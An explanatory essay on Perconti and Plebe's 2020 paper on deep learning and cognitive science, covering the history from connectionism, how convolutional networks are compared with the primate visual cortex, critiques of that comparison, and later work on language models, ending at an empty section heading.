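# Perconti and Plebe's "Deep learning and cognitive science" (2020)

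## The paper's thesis and the path from connectionism to deep learning

Pietro Perconti and Alessio Plebe's *Deep learning and cognitive science*, published in the journal *Cognition* in October 2020, is a paper in the philosophy of cognitive science. Cognitive science is the joint study of the mind by psychologists, linguists, philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. The paper concerns deep learning, the training of artificial neural networks with many layers. By 2020 deep learning had transformed artificial intelligence (AI) and brought machines close to human performance on many cognitive tasks. Perconti and Plebe argue that cognitive science must take account of deep learning, even though engineers developed it for engineering purposes.

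Perconti and Plebe first trace deep learning back to connectionism, an older research programme that models the mind with networks of simple units whose connections change through learning. They find a "remarkable continuity" between the two, as well as differences. They then consider how deep learning could help with particular cognitive topics, from perception to language, especially where machines perform about as well as people. They also raise questions for cognitive scientists, such as why certain image-recognition networks, which have no body, do not act and take no account of context, come closer than any other model to the activity of the brain's visual system.

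The thesis is weaker than it may sound. A reader could accept that cognitive science must come to terms with deep learning while rejecting the idea that the mind works by deep learning.

Perconti came to the topic from philosophy and Plebe from engineering. Perconti, a professor of philosophy of mind at the University of Messina, wrote his doctoral thesis on language and representation in classical German thought and works mainly on consciousness and social cognition. Plebe's *Curriculum Vitae* (2021) lists a degree in electronic engineering from 1981, then almost two decades of image processing and robotics for agriculture in Sicily, including a neural controller for an orange-picking robot. He later took a doctorate in philosophy of language, built neural models of vision, word learning and moral behaviour, and became a professor of philosophy of science at Messina. The two have written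 together for years, and followed the 2020 paper with a book, *The Future of the Artificial Mind* (2022).

### How a network learns

An artificial neural network consists of units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that measures its strength. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the products and passes on the result, usually after a simple adjustment such as replacing any value below a threshold with zero. The units form layers. The input layer holds the data (such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture), the output layer holds the answer, and any layers in between are hidden layers. All the units do much the same arithmetic, so what a network can do depends mostly on its weights, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* explains.

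Nobody sets those weights by hand. Training starts from random values, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the error

The gradient is the rate at which the error grows as the weight grows. The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

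The smallest possible network has one connection. If the input is 2, the target is 6 and the weight is 1, the network predicts 1 × 2 = 2. The error, defined as half the square of the difference between prediction and target, is (2 − 6)² / 2 = 8. The gradient is that difference times the input, (2 − 6) × 2 = −8. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weight is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8. The network now predicts 3.6, and the error falls to 2.88. The ideal weight is 3, and each further step closes 40% of the remaining distance, taking the weight to 2.28, then about 2.57. With a learning rate above 0.5, each step would overshoot by more than the last and the error would grow, which gives some idea of why training takes skill.

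Hidden layers make it harder to correct the weights, because the error appears at the output and the weights may be many layers before it. Backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. Suppose two connections stand in a row, so that the prediction is second weight × first weight × input. By the chain rule, the gradient for the first weight is (prediction − target) × second weight × input. The algorithm computes the error once, at the output, and carries it backwards, multiplying it by the weights along the way.

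Backpropagation computes the gradients, and a separate method, such as stochastic gradient descent, uses them to correct the network's weights. This method bases each correction on a random sample of the training data instead of the whole set. The steps are noisier but need far less computation, so a computer can take a great many of them.

### What deep learning inherited and what it changed

Most of this machinery is old. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proved that networks of simplified neurons can in principle compute any logical function, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt showed with his perceptron that a network with adjustable weights could learn to classify patterns. Symbolic theories, which compare the mind to a digital computer running a program, nevertheless dominated cognitive science. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) attributes connectionism's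 revival in the 1980s to hidden layers, backpropagation and distributed representation.

In a distributed representation, a network stores a category as a pattern of activity across many units rather than in a single dedicated unit. For example, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained NETtalk, a 1987 network, to pronounce written English by giving it text paired with the correct sounds. It learned to separate vowels from consonants, and each category had a characteristic pattern across all the hidden units, with no single unit for "vowel".

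David Rumelhart and James McClelland trained another network of the period to produce the past tense of English verbs. It learned 460 verbs in about 200 rounds of training. Psychologists were interested because, while learning, it made mistakes like "broked", much as children do. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that it handled some unfamiliar regular verbs badly, and took this as a sign that networks match patterns without mastering rules.

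Like earlier connectionist models, deep networks learn their weights from examples, spread their representations over many units and use backpropagation. In *How Neurons in Deep Models Relate with Neurons in the Brain*, Pavone and Plebe (2021) reduce this inheritance to one idea, the central role that connectionism gave to learning.

The most visible change is depth. Networks of the 1980s and early 1990s typically had one or two hidden layers, while deep networks have from five to several hundred. Extra layers help because each can build on what the previous one detected. For example, edges combine into lines, lines into angles, angles into shapes, and shapes into objects. Mathematicians have also proved that a deeper network can be exponentially more powerful than a shallower one with the same number of units.

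Connectionists did not simply add layers because, according to *Making sense of transformer success* (Angius, Perconti et al., 2025), which Plebe co-wrote, backpropagation stopped working well as networks grew, and even going from one hidden layer to two was hard. The paper credits the breakthrough to modern training methods that use stochastic gradient descent. Deep networks still need backpropagation as well, and *The New Associationism* (2026) describes the successes of deep learning as successes of many-layered networks that learn by backpropagation. The Stanford Encyclopedia's account puts more weight on the design of the networks and on graphics processors, which do the necessary arithmetic in parallel. These explanations are compatible, and the history probably needs all of them.

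The turning point came in December 2012, with a paper by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton that Perconti and Plebe cite. The three trained a network on 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, to sort them into 1,000 classes. The network was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same small filters across the whole image, layer after layer. After five convolutional layers, it had three in which every unit connected to every unit in the layer before. To keep the network from memorising its training pictures, Krizhevsky and his colleagues used dropout, which switches off some units at random during training. Angius and colleagues count this network among the first artificial systems with a visual recognition ability similar to that of humans. The jump from 460 verbs to 1.2 million photographs also gives a fair idea of how much the training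 data had grown. Language followed about five years after vision, with even more data. Llama 3, a 2024 language model, learned from 15 trillion words and pieces of words.

The aims had changed as well. Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to know how people learn verbs, while the developers of deep learning wanted systems that worked. Pavone and Plebe argue that the developers' partial indifference to real neurons helped them succeed because it left them free to keep whatever improved performance.

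It is hard to say how large a break all this amounts to, and Plebe's own papers describe it differently. In 2021 he and Pavone wrote of "minor tweaks" that had resurrected a stagnant approach; in 2025 he and his co-authors called the change in training methods an "epochal shift". Both descriptions can be right, if small changes to the mathematics had very large effects. But the original programme had not given good reason to expect those effects. According to *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019), it was far from clear in the 1980s that the networks of the day could scale up to human abilities, and few people imagined how far their successors would.

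### The objection from structured thought

Cognitive scientists had a reason to be wary of this revival. In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in the same journal, *Cognition*, that connectionism could not explain a basic feature of thought, which they called systematicity. Anyone who understands the sentence "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". The classical, symbolic view explains this by holding that the mind represents "John", "loves" and "Mary" as separate symbols and works out the meaning of the whole from the parts, so whoever can process one sentence can process the other. A network, by contrast, can learn to recognise the first sentence and fail on the second. In 1990 Fodor and Brian McLaughlin conceded that some networks may turn out systematic, but argued that nothing in connectionism guarantees it, and that a lucky accident does not explain why human thought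 is so pervasively systematic.

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could in principle do what a symbolic computer does, since one can build a network that copies a computer's circuits. They objected that connectionism would then offer no distinct theory of the mind, only an account of the hardware on which the symbols run.

David Chalmers replied that the argument would rule out systematicity in every neural network, including one that implements a symbolic system. Since the brain is a neural network, human thought could not be systematic either. Other critics pointed out that a programmer can just as easily write a symbolic system that handles "John loves Mary" but not "Mary loves John", because systematicity depends on which rules the system contains. This second reply seems more damaging because it removes the advantage that Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed for symbolic systems, though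 it leaves systematicity unexplained for both sides.

The evidence was mixed shortly before the 2020 paper. In 2018, João Loula, Marco Baroni and Brenden Lake trained networks to carry out commands in a miniature language. The networks correctly interpreted commands containing "jump around right", a phrase absent from their training, but did very badly on commands longer than those they had practised on. Later language models have made poor performance a much weaker basis for Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection. But better performance doesn't meet their demand for an explanation of why thought has its structure, because a system can behave systematically without anyone knowing why.

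According to *The New Associationism*, scepticism about connectionism was widespread among philosophers, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 paper is a classic statement of it. But their argument is probably not the only reason for the slow uptake of deep networks. In *Deep Unsupervised Learning on a Desktop PC*, Testolin, Stoianov and colleagues (2013) say that the simulations involved millions of weights and seemed to require people who could program parallel hardware, which might explain why the approach had hardly left the machine-learning community. In *A neural network walks into a lab*, Ma and Peters (2020) still described the use of deep networks as models of human behaviour as being in its early stages. Perconti and Plebe were therefore writing before the approach was well established, though others were working on it too.

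### The exaptation analogy

Their most distinctive idea is to compare deep learning to exaptation in biology, the use of a trait for a function other than the one for which natural selection favoured it. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before they helped any of them to fly. Perconti and Plebe suggest that deep learning similarly developed under pressure to solve engineering problems and then proved fruitful for the study of cognition.

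This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses deep networks because engineers built them without considering psychology. A tool's scientific use does not depend on its origin. Psychologists, for example, routinely use Student's t-test, whose inventor worked for the Guinness brewery.

Deep learning's engineering origin may even help the paper's case. A network's resemblance to the brain proves little if a modeller designed it to be there, but it calls for an explanation if the developers cared only about performance. However, the layout of convolutional networks originally came from anatomical studies of the mammalian brain, so part of the likeness was there from the start.

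The feather analogy fits the history imperfectly. Rosenblatt was a psychologist, as *Machine Learning in Psychometrics and Psychological Research* notes, and the two volumes that relaunched neural networks in 1986 were subtitled *Explorations in the microstructure of cognition*. Neural networks were first used to study the mind, then passed to engineers, and later returned to cognitive science with many more layers. Their usefulness to the field is therefore less surprising than the word "exaptation" implies.

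The feather analogy cannot show that a deep network is a true model of the mind. A feather fulfills its new function if it keeps the bird in the air. A deep network's new function would be to explain cognition, and good performance doesn't prove that it does, because two systems can reach the same answers in different ways. Plebe does not claim otherwise. He and Pavone cite the 2020 paper when they write that the analogy between artificial and biological neurons looks increasingly inconsistent, and they defend the idea that artificial and biological cognition have no common measure.

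In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner draws the bolder conclusion that the achievements of deep learning vindicate a moderate empiricism, roughly the view that the mind acquires most of its knowledge through experience. This claim needs evidence about how the networks get their results, which is hard to obtain. *How Can Deep Neural Networks Inform Theory in Psychological Science?* starts from the problem that even a network's designers may be unable to interpret it, which leaves its significance for theories of human cognition unclear.

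The 2020 paper has proved a good forecast of what cognitive scientists would find useful. According to *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (2026), the best cognitive models are now often neural networks, although researchers rarely understand the algorithms those networks carry out.

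## Image-recognition networks and the visual cortex

Perconti and Plebe ask why convolutional networks are the best available models of the brain's visual system. They call these networks "disembodied, inactive, unaware of context, and static". Each adjective refers to the lack of something that is essential according to some influential theory of mind. If those theories are right, such networks should not be the best models available.

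Embodied theories hold that cognition depends on the kind of body an animal has. Human eyes, for example, see sharply in only about 2 degrees of the visual field, roughly the width of a thumbnail at arm's length, and people compensate by moving their eyes about three times a second. An image-recognition network processes a whole photograph at once, with equal sharpness throughout and no eye movements.

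Enactive theories go further and treat perception as something an animal does. In J. Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë's well-known sensorimotor account (2001), seeing is a way of exploring the world that relies on practical knowledge of how sensations change with movement. When someone tilts a dinner plate, its outline on the retina narrows from a circle to an ellipse, but a person who has mastered such regularities still sees a round plate. A network that only receives photographs cannot learn these regularities by moving or handling objects.

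Situated theories stress the surroundings and the task in which thinking takes place. A network may use clues from the background of a photograph, but it has no information about what came before or what anyone wants to do with the object. Storrs and Kriegeskorte (2019) explain in *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* that signals in a feedforward network travel only from input to output, so the network computes a fixed mapping with no further dynamics. The brain's activity keeps changing after a picture appears, partly through feedback connections, and many enactive theorists regard this change over time as part of cognition.

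### How a convolutional network works

Each filter in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights. For example, a filter with three rows and three columns might have −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and +1 in the right. At each position, the network multiplies the nine weights by the brightness of the nine pixels beneath them and adds up the products. The sum is 3 over a patch that is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) elsewhere. It is 0 over an evenly bright patch, because the two outer columns cancel. This filter therefore detects vertical edges with the bright side on the right. The results from all positions form a feature map, which records where the feature occurs in the picture.

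Every position shares the same nine weights, so there are few to learn. A single unit connected to every pixel of a 224-by-224-pixel picture would need 50,176 weights. Sharing weights also builds in the sensible assumption that an edge or a bird's wing may appear anywhere in the picture.

The network usually replaces negative sums with zero and then pools, keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of the map. If four neighbouring values are 0, 3, 1 and 0, the pooled value is 3, and it often stays the same when the object moves by a pixel. The next layer applies its own filters to the pooled maps. After several rounds, fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each category.

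Object recognition in primates depends on the ventral stream, a chain of brain areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, whose work inspired the design of image-recognition networks, proposed around 1960 that "complex" cells in V1 combine the signals of "simple" cells, much as pooling combines the outputs of a filter. Further along the stream, neurons respond to more complicated shapes and tolerate larger changes in position and size. The layers of a trained network might therefore resemble the areas of the stream.

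### How to compare a network with a brain

A network's units do not correspond one to one with neurons, so researchers compare them indirectly. Representational similarity analysis compares how the network and a brain area group pictures. Suppose the brain area responds similarly to a cat and a dog (a dissimilarity of 0.2), but very differently to a dog and a lorry (0.8) or a cat and a lorry (0.9). If the network's values for the same pairs are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, the pairs have the same order in both and the rank correlation is 1. If the network's last two values are swapped, two of the three comparisons between pairs agree and one disagrees, so the correlation falls to (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. With 96 pictures, there are 4,560 pairs to rank.

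The other common method predicts recorded activity directly. Researchers show the same pictures to an animal and a network, then fit a formula for each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the activity of network units. They test the formula on pictures left out of the fitting. This shows how well the network predicts each neuron or patch of cortex separately, but it requires thousands of fitted weights, which representational similarity analysis doesn't always need.

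Both methods have to allow for noise. A neuron responds a little differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model could not predict every response. The best achievable score is called the noise ceiling, and researchers estimate it from repeated showings or from the agreement between individuals. Suppose, for illustration, that a network's predictions correlate with the recordings at 0.48 and the ceiling is 0.80. The corrected score is then 0.48 / 0.80 = 0.60. Some studies instead report explained variance, the square of the correlation, which here would be 0.36. A score of 60% in one paper and 36% in another may therefore describe equally good models.

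### The studies of 2014 and 2015

Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, made 1,960 computer-generated pictures of 49 objects from seven categories, such as cars, fruits and animals. The objects varied in size, position and angle, and each picture had a different random background. Two macaques saw each picture for a tenth of a second while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. The researchers took equal numbers of recording sites and network units, added noise to the units to match the noise in the recordings, and measured how easily a classifier could read an object's category from each set.

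A network built by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus matched the IT sites. Simple models of V1 and V2 did little better than chance, as did HMAX, an older model that imitates the ventral stream. When Cadieu and colleagues used the networks to predict the activity of individual IT sites, the networks did about as well as recordings from V4, but none accounted for all the activity that could be explained given the noise. The networks and V4 also tended to succeed on different sites. Their scores across sites correlated at only 0.48, compared with 0.96 between two of the networks. Two predictors with equal overall scores may therefore resemble IT in quite different ways.

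Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014), in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, compared 37 model representations with IT in people and monkeys, using 96 colour pictures of faces, bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The human data came from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen, and the monkey data came from recordings in two animals. Measured by representational similarity, the seventh of the eight layers of Krizhevsky's network best matched human IT, with a correlation of 0.24. The correlation was 0.03 for the first layer and 0.17 for a combination of 27 other models.

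The noise ceiling, which is the correlation a perfect model could reach, was somewhere between 0.26 and 0.48, so the best layer had reached between half and almost all of it. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte raised the correlation into this range, to 0.38, by adding classifiers for animate things, faces and bodies, and by weighting the parts to fit human IT. The result held even on pictures left out of the fitting. However, the added classifiers built in divisions that the researchers already knew IT to have.

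HMAX, which takes much of its design from neuroscience, had a best score of only 0.14. But HMAX had learned from 884 pictures and Krizhevsky's network from 1.2 million, so the study cannot separate the effect of design from that of training. The low score is therefore weak evidence against copying the brain.

Güçlü and van Gerven (2014) asked which network layer matches which visual area in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, a preprint of an article published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2015. They used fMRI recordings from one person, with 1,750 greyscale photographs to fit their formulas and 120 to test them. They assigned each voxel (a small cube of brain tissue) to the layer that best predicted its activity. The average assigned layer rose steadily along the stream, from 1.8 in V1 to 2.3 in V2, 3.0 in V4 and 4.9 in the lateral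 occipital complex, an object-selective area further on. From activity across these areas, they also correctly identified every test photograph from among 1,870 candidates.

The orderly match between layers and areas is probably the most striking result of this period, because the network's training included no brain data. But only 13% of the 25,915 voxels were predictable enough to include, and prediction was worse in the later areas (0.30) than in V1 (0.51). Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics*, found a similar order using representational similarity, and found it also in the dorsal stream, the pathway that processes motion and helps guide action.

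### What the experiments left out

The design of these experiments partly explains the puzzle. In the study by Cadieu and colleagues, the macaques kept their eyes still and had no task beyond looking. Each picture appeared too briefly for an eye movement to help, the backgrounds were unrelated to the objects, and the researchers averaged the neural activity over a single window of a tenth of a second. The experiment removed most of what embodied, enactive and situated theorists consider important, which makes it less surprising that a network without a body, actions, context or a sense of time does well under those conditions.

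Cadieu and colleagues chose the conditions to isolate what primates can recognise in one glance. This ability counts against any theory on which an animal must move to recognise each object. It leaves open whether movement matters during a longer look, or in the years when an animal is learning to see. The networks show that an enormous set of labelled photographs can replace some of that learning, though people with bodies had to take and label the photographs.

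### The objection from controlled experiments

In December 2022 a group led by the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra et al., 2022) that a network can predict brain activity without working as the brain does. Good predictions therefore don't establish that a network is a good model of vision. A digital clock, for example, perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, although their mechanisms are entirely different.

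They support this with an experiment by Marin Dujmović and others, who trained networks on photographs in which a small patch of pixels indicated the category, and the networks learned to rely on the patch. When the researchers placed the patches so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in macaque IT, the networks scored about as high on representational similarity as networks trained on ordinary photographs, even though monkeys don't recognise objects by such patches.

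Ordinary photographs also contain clues, though less convenient ones than the artificial patches. Shape and texture usually go together, so a network that responds to fur may predict the activity of neurons that respond to the shape of a cat. Bowers and colleagues therefore want experiments that change one feature at a time, and they review many in which networks and people respond differently.

In one experiment, Robert Geirhos and others made an image with the shape of a cat and the skin texture of an elephant. People call it a cat. A standard network classified it as an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. Later researchers made networks rely more on shape by changing their training, which suggests that the reliance on texture comes at least partly from the training data.

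Nicholas Baker and others then asked what kind of shape information networks use. They altered silhouettes, which contain no texture, in two ways. Making the outline jagged destroys the local contours but keeps the overall form of, say, a camel. Rearranging the parts destroys the overall form but keeps many of the local contours. People do better with the jagged silhouettes, while the networks did better with the rearranged ones.

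A third result comes from work on crowding. People can judge quite accurately whether the upper of two short vertical lines lies to the left or right of the lower one. A square drawn around the lines makes this much harder. Adding more squares in a row on either side makes it easier again, apparently because the visual system groups the squares and separates them from the lines. Standard convolutional networks do not show this recovery, but a model that Stephen Grossberg and others designed around grouping reproduces part of it.

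### The replies

The journal published the article with commentaries, many by researchers who build and test such networks. Felix Wichmann, a co-author of the cat and elephant study, replied with two colleagues that they saw no evidence that future networks could not overcome at least some of these failures. They also argued that science needs both prediction and explanation, because an explanation that predicts nothing is not trustworthy. Bradley Love and Robert Mok objected to a return to "toy models" that handle a few laboratory findings but cannot process a photograph. James DiCarlo and others asked the critics what better model of the ventral stream they could offer.

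In their response, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers and colleagues deny that they want to abandon deep networks. They recommend continuing to work on them alongside other models, and using controlled experiments to test them. They agree that prediction matters, but say that a successful prediction supports an explanation only if the experiment rules out other reasons for the success. As better models, they cite several that explain particular findings about human vision, and they reject the demand that every model first recognise photographs.

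Bowers and colleagues have the stronger argument about whether a model's accurate predictions show that it shares the brain's mechanisms. They say DiCarlo and his co-authors never addressed the problem of misleading clues. The two sides are more evenly matched on which models to use, because a model that explains crowding but cannot recognise a cat leaves out the ability that made vision so hard to explain. Bowers and colleagues also concede that networks have succeeded in some controlled tests. For example, networks trained without labels reproduced human illusions about how glossy a surface is.

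The objection does less damage to Perconti and Plebe than to bolder enthusiasts. They wrote that convolutional networks came closest to patterns of activation in the visual cortex, which is a claim about prediction, and then asked why. Their question would still have an answer, though a disappointing one, if the reason is that the networks and the cortex both track features that go together in photographs.

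### Whether the 2020 claim still holds

The word "static" was already in doubt when the paper came out. In May 2020 Ma and Peters cited several studies in which recurrent networks, which have sideways and feedback connections, produced more brain-like representations and behaviour than much deeper feedforward networks. One recurrent network, CORnet-S, was arguably the best model of the ventral stream at the time. But it still classified objects largely by texture, and its errors on individual pictures agreed with people's at close to the rate expected by chance.

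Size has had mixed effects. Bowers and colleagues report from the commentaries that networks that recognise objects better had begun to score worse on Brain-Score, a public ranking of models by their fit to brain and behavioural data. But Wichmann's group pointed to a network trained on four billion pictures that came much closer to human behaviour. That network was a transformer, which does not depend on convolution. Since transformers and convolutional networks predict brain activity about equally well, their similarity to the brain cannot depend much on convolution itself.

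Networks trained on video bear more directly on the objection that these models lack a body. *STSBench*, which presents a dataset of recordings from the dorsal stream, reviews a comparison by Patrick Mineault and others between networks trained to recognise actions and a network trained to estimate the viewer's own movement from video. Mineault's group concluded that the dorsal stream is optimised for estimating self-motion. This gives embodied theorists some support, because the useful training task concerned a moving observer, but the network itself had no body and did not move.

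Even the match between layers and areas is in dispute. *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* describes an analysis designed to replicate it. But Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam, using a more powerful fMRI design, found a strong match only between early layers and V1 for familiar objects, and none at any layer for unfamiliar ones. In *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, Sexton and Love (2022) fed brain activity into a network and measured how well it could then classify pictures. Activity from every area, even V1, worked best in the later layers. Accuracy was low throughout, as Bowers and colleagues point out, falling from about 80% to under 10% in one experiment, so this method has not settled the dispute either.

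The 2020 claim is therefore best supported in a narrower form. Networks without bodies predict ventral stream activity during brief looks at still pictures better than the older models researchers tested against them, but those networks need not be convolutional or static. Researchers still disagree about how much such predictions reveal, and *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) proposes another way to evaluate how well models align with brains.

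## Limits of networks as explanations, and the extension to language

A network that shares a few features with the visual cortex may predict its activity well, but Perconti and Plebe (2021), in *Brain Inspiration Is Not Panacea*, argue that deep learning has produced surprising evidence against the idea that a closer copy of the brain would do better still. They review two cases, learning rules and vision, in which engineers succeeded with methods that differ from the brain's.

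Perconti and Plebe suggest two explanations and point out that both may be true. Scientists may know too little about how the brain solves a problem to turn its solution into an algorithm. If so, better neuroscience should eventually lead to better machines. The brain's solution may also not be the best one for a digital computer, in which case the most capable machine may be a poor guide to how people think.

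Pavone and Plebe cite this paper when they write that the advantages have disappeared every time researchers copied biological learning in more detail. Their example is the Boltzmann machine, a network that Geoffrey Hinton and others developed in the 1980s. Its units switch on and off at random, with probabilities that depend on their neighbours. Training compares how the network behaves when data fix the state of some units with how it behaves when it runs freely:

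change in weight = learning rate × (share of time both units are on with data − share of time both are on without)

If two units are on together 60% of the time with the data and 40% without, a learning rate of 0.1 raises the weight between them by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The rule is more plausible for a brain than backpropagation because each connection needs information only about the two units it joins. But the network must run for a long time to produce reliable averages, and Boltzmann machines never performed as well as networks trained by backpropagation. In 2018 Hinton and others tested newer, more biologically plausible learning methods, which also performed much worse than backpropagation on large benchmarks.

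Spaun, a brain model by Chris Eliasmith's group, shows the same split. Its layout broadly follows the cortex and several structures beneath it, and Pavone and Plebe consider such models excellent for exploring cognition but uncompetitive in applications. All this evidence concerns performance, so it gives no reason to prefer deep networks as explanations of the mind.

### Whether the two kinds of cognition can be compared

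Pavone and Plebe add a third explanation, that human and artificial cognition are incommensurable, meaning they have no common measure. They take this thesis from the philosopher Beatrice Fazi. Evolution was limited to materials that living tissue can use, which ruled out metals and semiconductors, so neurons carry electrical signals with ions such as sodium and potassium. Pavone and Plebe consider the result neither better nor worse than a computer, because the two are not comparable.

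Fazi gives the example of a handwritten zero, which a person might recognise as a vertical oval. A network receives thousands of scans as arrays of numbers and finds patterns of light and dark pixels that no programmer would have thought of. Pavone and Plebe also mention AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go without studying human games. It became stronger than all its predecessors and played differently from people.

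The zero is weaker evidence than it looks. Human vision also starts from a pattern of light and dark, on the retina, and a network may represent something like an oval in its later layers. Finding out whether it does requires the kind of comparison that the thesis seems to rule out.

Pavone and Plebe's incommensurability thesis would undercut the 2020 paper if it were applied strictly. The claim that convolutional networks come closer than other models to the activity of the visual cortex requires a scale for measuring closeness. But Pavone and Plebe do not apply the thesis strictly. They exempt computer vision from their conclusion that comparisons between brains and networks have failed, and they spend much of their article comparing how the two learn. Perconti did not co-write that article, so he is not committed to the thesis.

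A looser version, that networks often reach their answers in unfamiliar ways, is compatible with the 2020 paper's argument and even supports it slightly. Pavone and Plebe describe a network for diagnosing eye disease that used previously unnoticed differences between male and female retinas, which researchers then began to investigate. However, such a network shows what information is enough to solve a problem without showing how people solve it.

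### Opacity

Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its weights, but it is hard to explain in terms a person can follow why those weights produce a particular output. Jenna Burrell, whose analysis Pavone and Plebe adopt, distinguishes this kind of opacity from trade secrecy and from a reader's lack of technical skill. Publishing the code removes secrecy, and education remedies a lack of skill, but neither removes the mismatch between the mathematics of a large network and reasoning on a human scale.

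Some tools try to explain a network through a simplified substitute. LIME, for instance, builds a readable approximation of the network to explain a single prediction. The user then has to know whether the approximation is faithful, which is hard to check when the network is opaque.

Pavone and Plebe argue that the opacity of deep networks cannot be excused the way the opacity of older neural networks could. The older networks imitated the brain, which nobody fully understands, but imitation of the brain does not account for the success of deep networks.

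Why deep learning succeeds is a separate puzzle. In a 2019 analysis that Pavone and Plebe draw on, Plebe and Grasso examined the two usual explanations, faster hardware and ideas from neuroscience, and judged both relevant but insufficient. They thought mathematics was more promising, although its results were scattered and covered only limited classes of networks.

If a network's error is convex, roughly a single valley with one bottom, a theorem guarantees that stochastic gradient descent will bring the error close to its lowest achievable value. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, so four times as many steps halve the guaranteed gap. Deep networks rarely meet the convexity condition, so the theorem usually cannot explain why training them works. Even a complete theory of why training works might not explain individual outputs, much as a theory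 of natural selection does not explain why a particular patient is ill.

### From images to language

Perconti and Plebe's later work is about neural language models, networks that can converse and write because they have learned to predict the next piece of a text. Most use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers called a vector. Its attention mechanism scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their scores.

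Angius and colleagues use a comparison from David Chalmers to explain how a task as seemingly modest as predicting the next token could produce conversation. Natural selection favours only reproductive fitness, yet it produced animals that see and fly, because these abilities improve fitness. A model might likewise acquire remarkable abilities because they improve its predictions.

Whether such a model understands anything is an old question. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook so well that his written answers pass for a native speaker's. Searle argued that the man understands nothing, and that a computer running a program doesn't either. Ten years later Stevan Harnad asked how symbols defined only by other symbols could connect with the world.

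In *Do Machines Really Understand Meaning? (Again)*, Perconti and Plebe (2023) argue that the success of deep learning has revived such criticisms without adding new arguments. They attribute the revival to the social impact of the new machines and find the criticisms inadequate given how deep networks handle meaning.

An argument may be sound even if it is old and its supporters have poor motives. Searle assumed from the outset that the conversation was perfect, so better conversation cannot refute him. Perconti and Plebe have a stronger argument when they appeal to how the networks represent meaning. Language models encode many relations of meaning in their vectors, which makes them a poor match for a rulebook of meaningless shapes. A follower of Searle can respond that the man in the room could do the vector arithmetic by hand and still understand no Chinese. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science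 in the Age of Deep Learning* describes a more direct answer to Harnad's problem, an argument that training can give a model's internal states functions that involve the world, and that these functions bring standards for representing the world correctly or incorrectly.

In a 2025 article, Angius and colleagues, including Perconti and Plebe, propose replacing the question "can machines think?" with "how can machines think?". They anticipate the objection that the first question must be answered before the second, and reply that whatever has happened must be possible. Once aeroplanes fly, engineers can study how they do it without first settling whether flight belongs by nature to birds.

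The comparison is imperfect because everyone agrees that aeroplanes fly, while the critics deny that any machine has thought. Angius and colleagues partly allow for this by asking doubters to grant, for the sake of argument, that one has. The concession matters little, since the models' performance needs an explanation whether or not it is called thought.

### Breaking an ability into parts

Angius and colleagues sort the available explanations into three kinds, all familiar from the study of human minds. A functional explanation divides a capacity into simpler ones, as physiologists explain circulation partly by the heart's capacity to pump. Researchers use tests from psychology to look for these simpler capacities in language models.

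Michal Kosinski, for example, gave OpenAI's models stories in which a character believes something that the reader knows to be false. GPT-3.5 did about as well as three-year-olds and GPT-4 about as well as seven-year-olds. But Tomer Ullman showed, also in 2023, that small changes to such stories could make a model fail even though it had passed the standard version.

Another group tested how models extend a property from one category to another. People who learn that cats have sesamoid bones are more willing to conclude that lions have them than that giraffes do. GPT-4 made similar judgements, but it differed from people when extra evidence should have weakened a conclusion. For example, if cats and lions have these bones, all mammals might, but people find this argument weaker once they learn that crocodiles have them too.

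Two systems can get similar scores by different methods. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend starting from the one thing researchers know exactly about an opaque model, the task it was trained on. A system that learned to predict text should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time if it was 29, presumably because "30" is more frequent in writing. A person who counts letters one by one would not be affected by how common the number is. Later models are far more capable, but the example shows how a pattern of errors can reveal a system's method when its total score does not.

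Angius and colleagues use the account of the philosopher Robert Cummins, who held that a list of simpler capacities explains nothing until one also identifies the component that carries out each one. The opacity of networks makes these components hard to find.

### Induction heads

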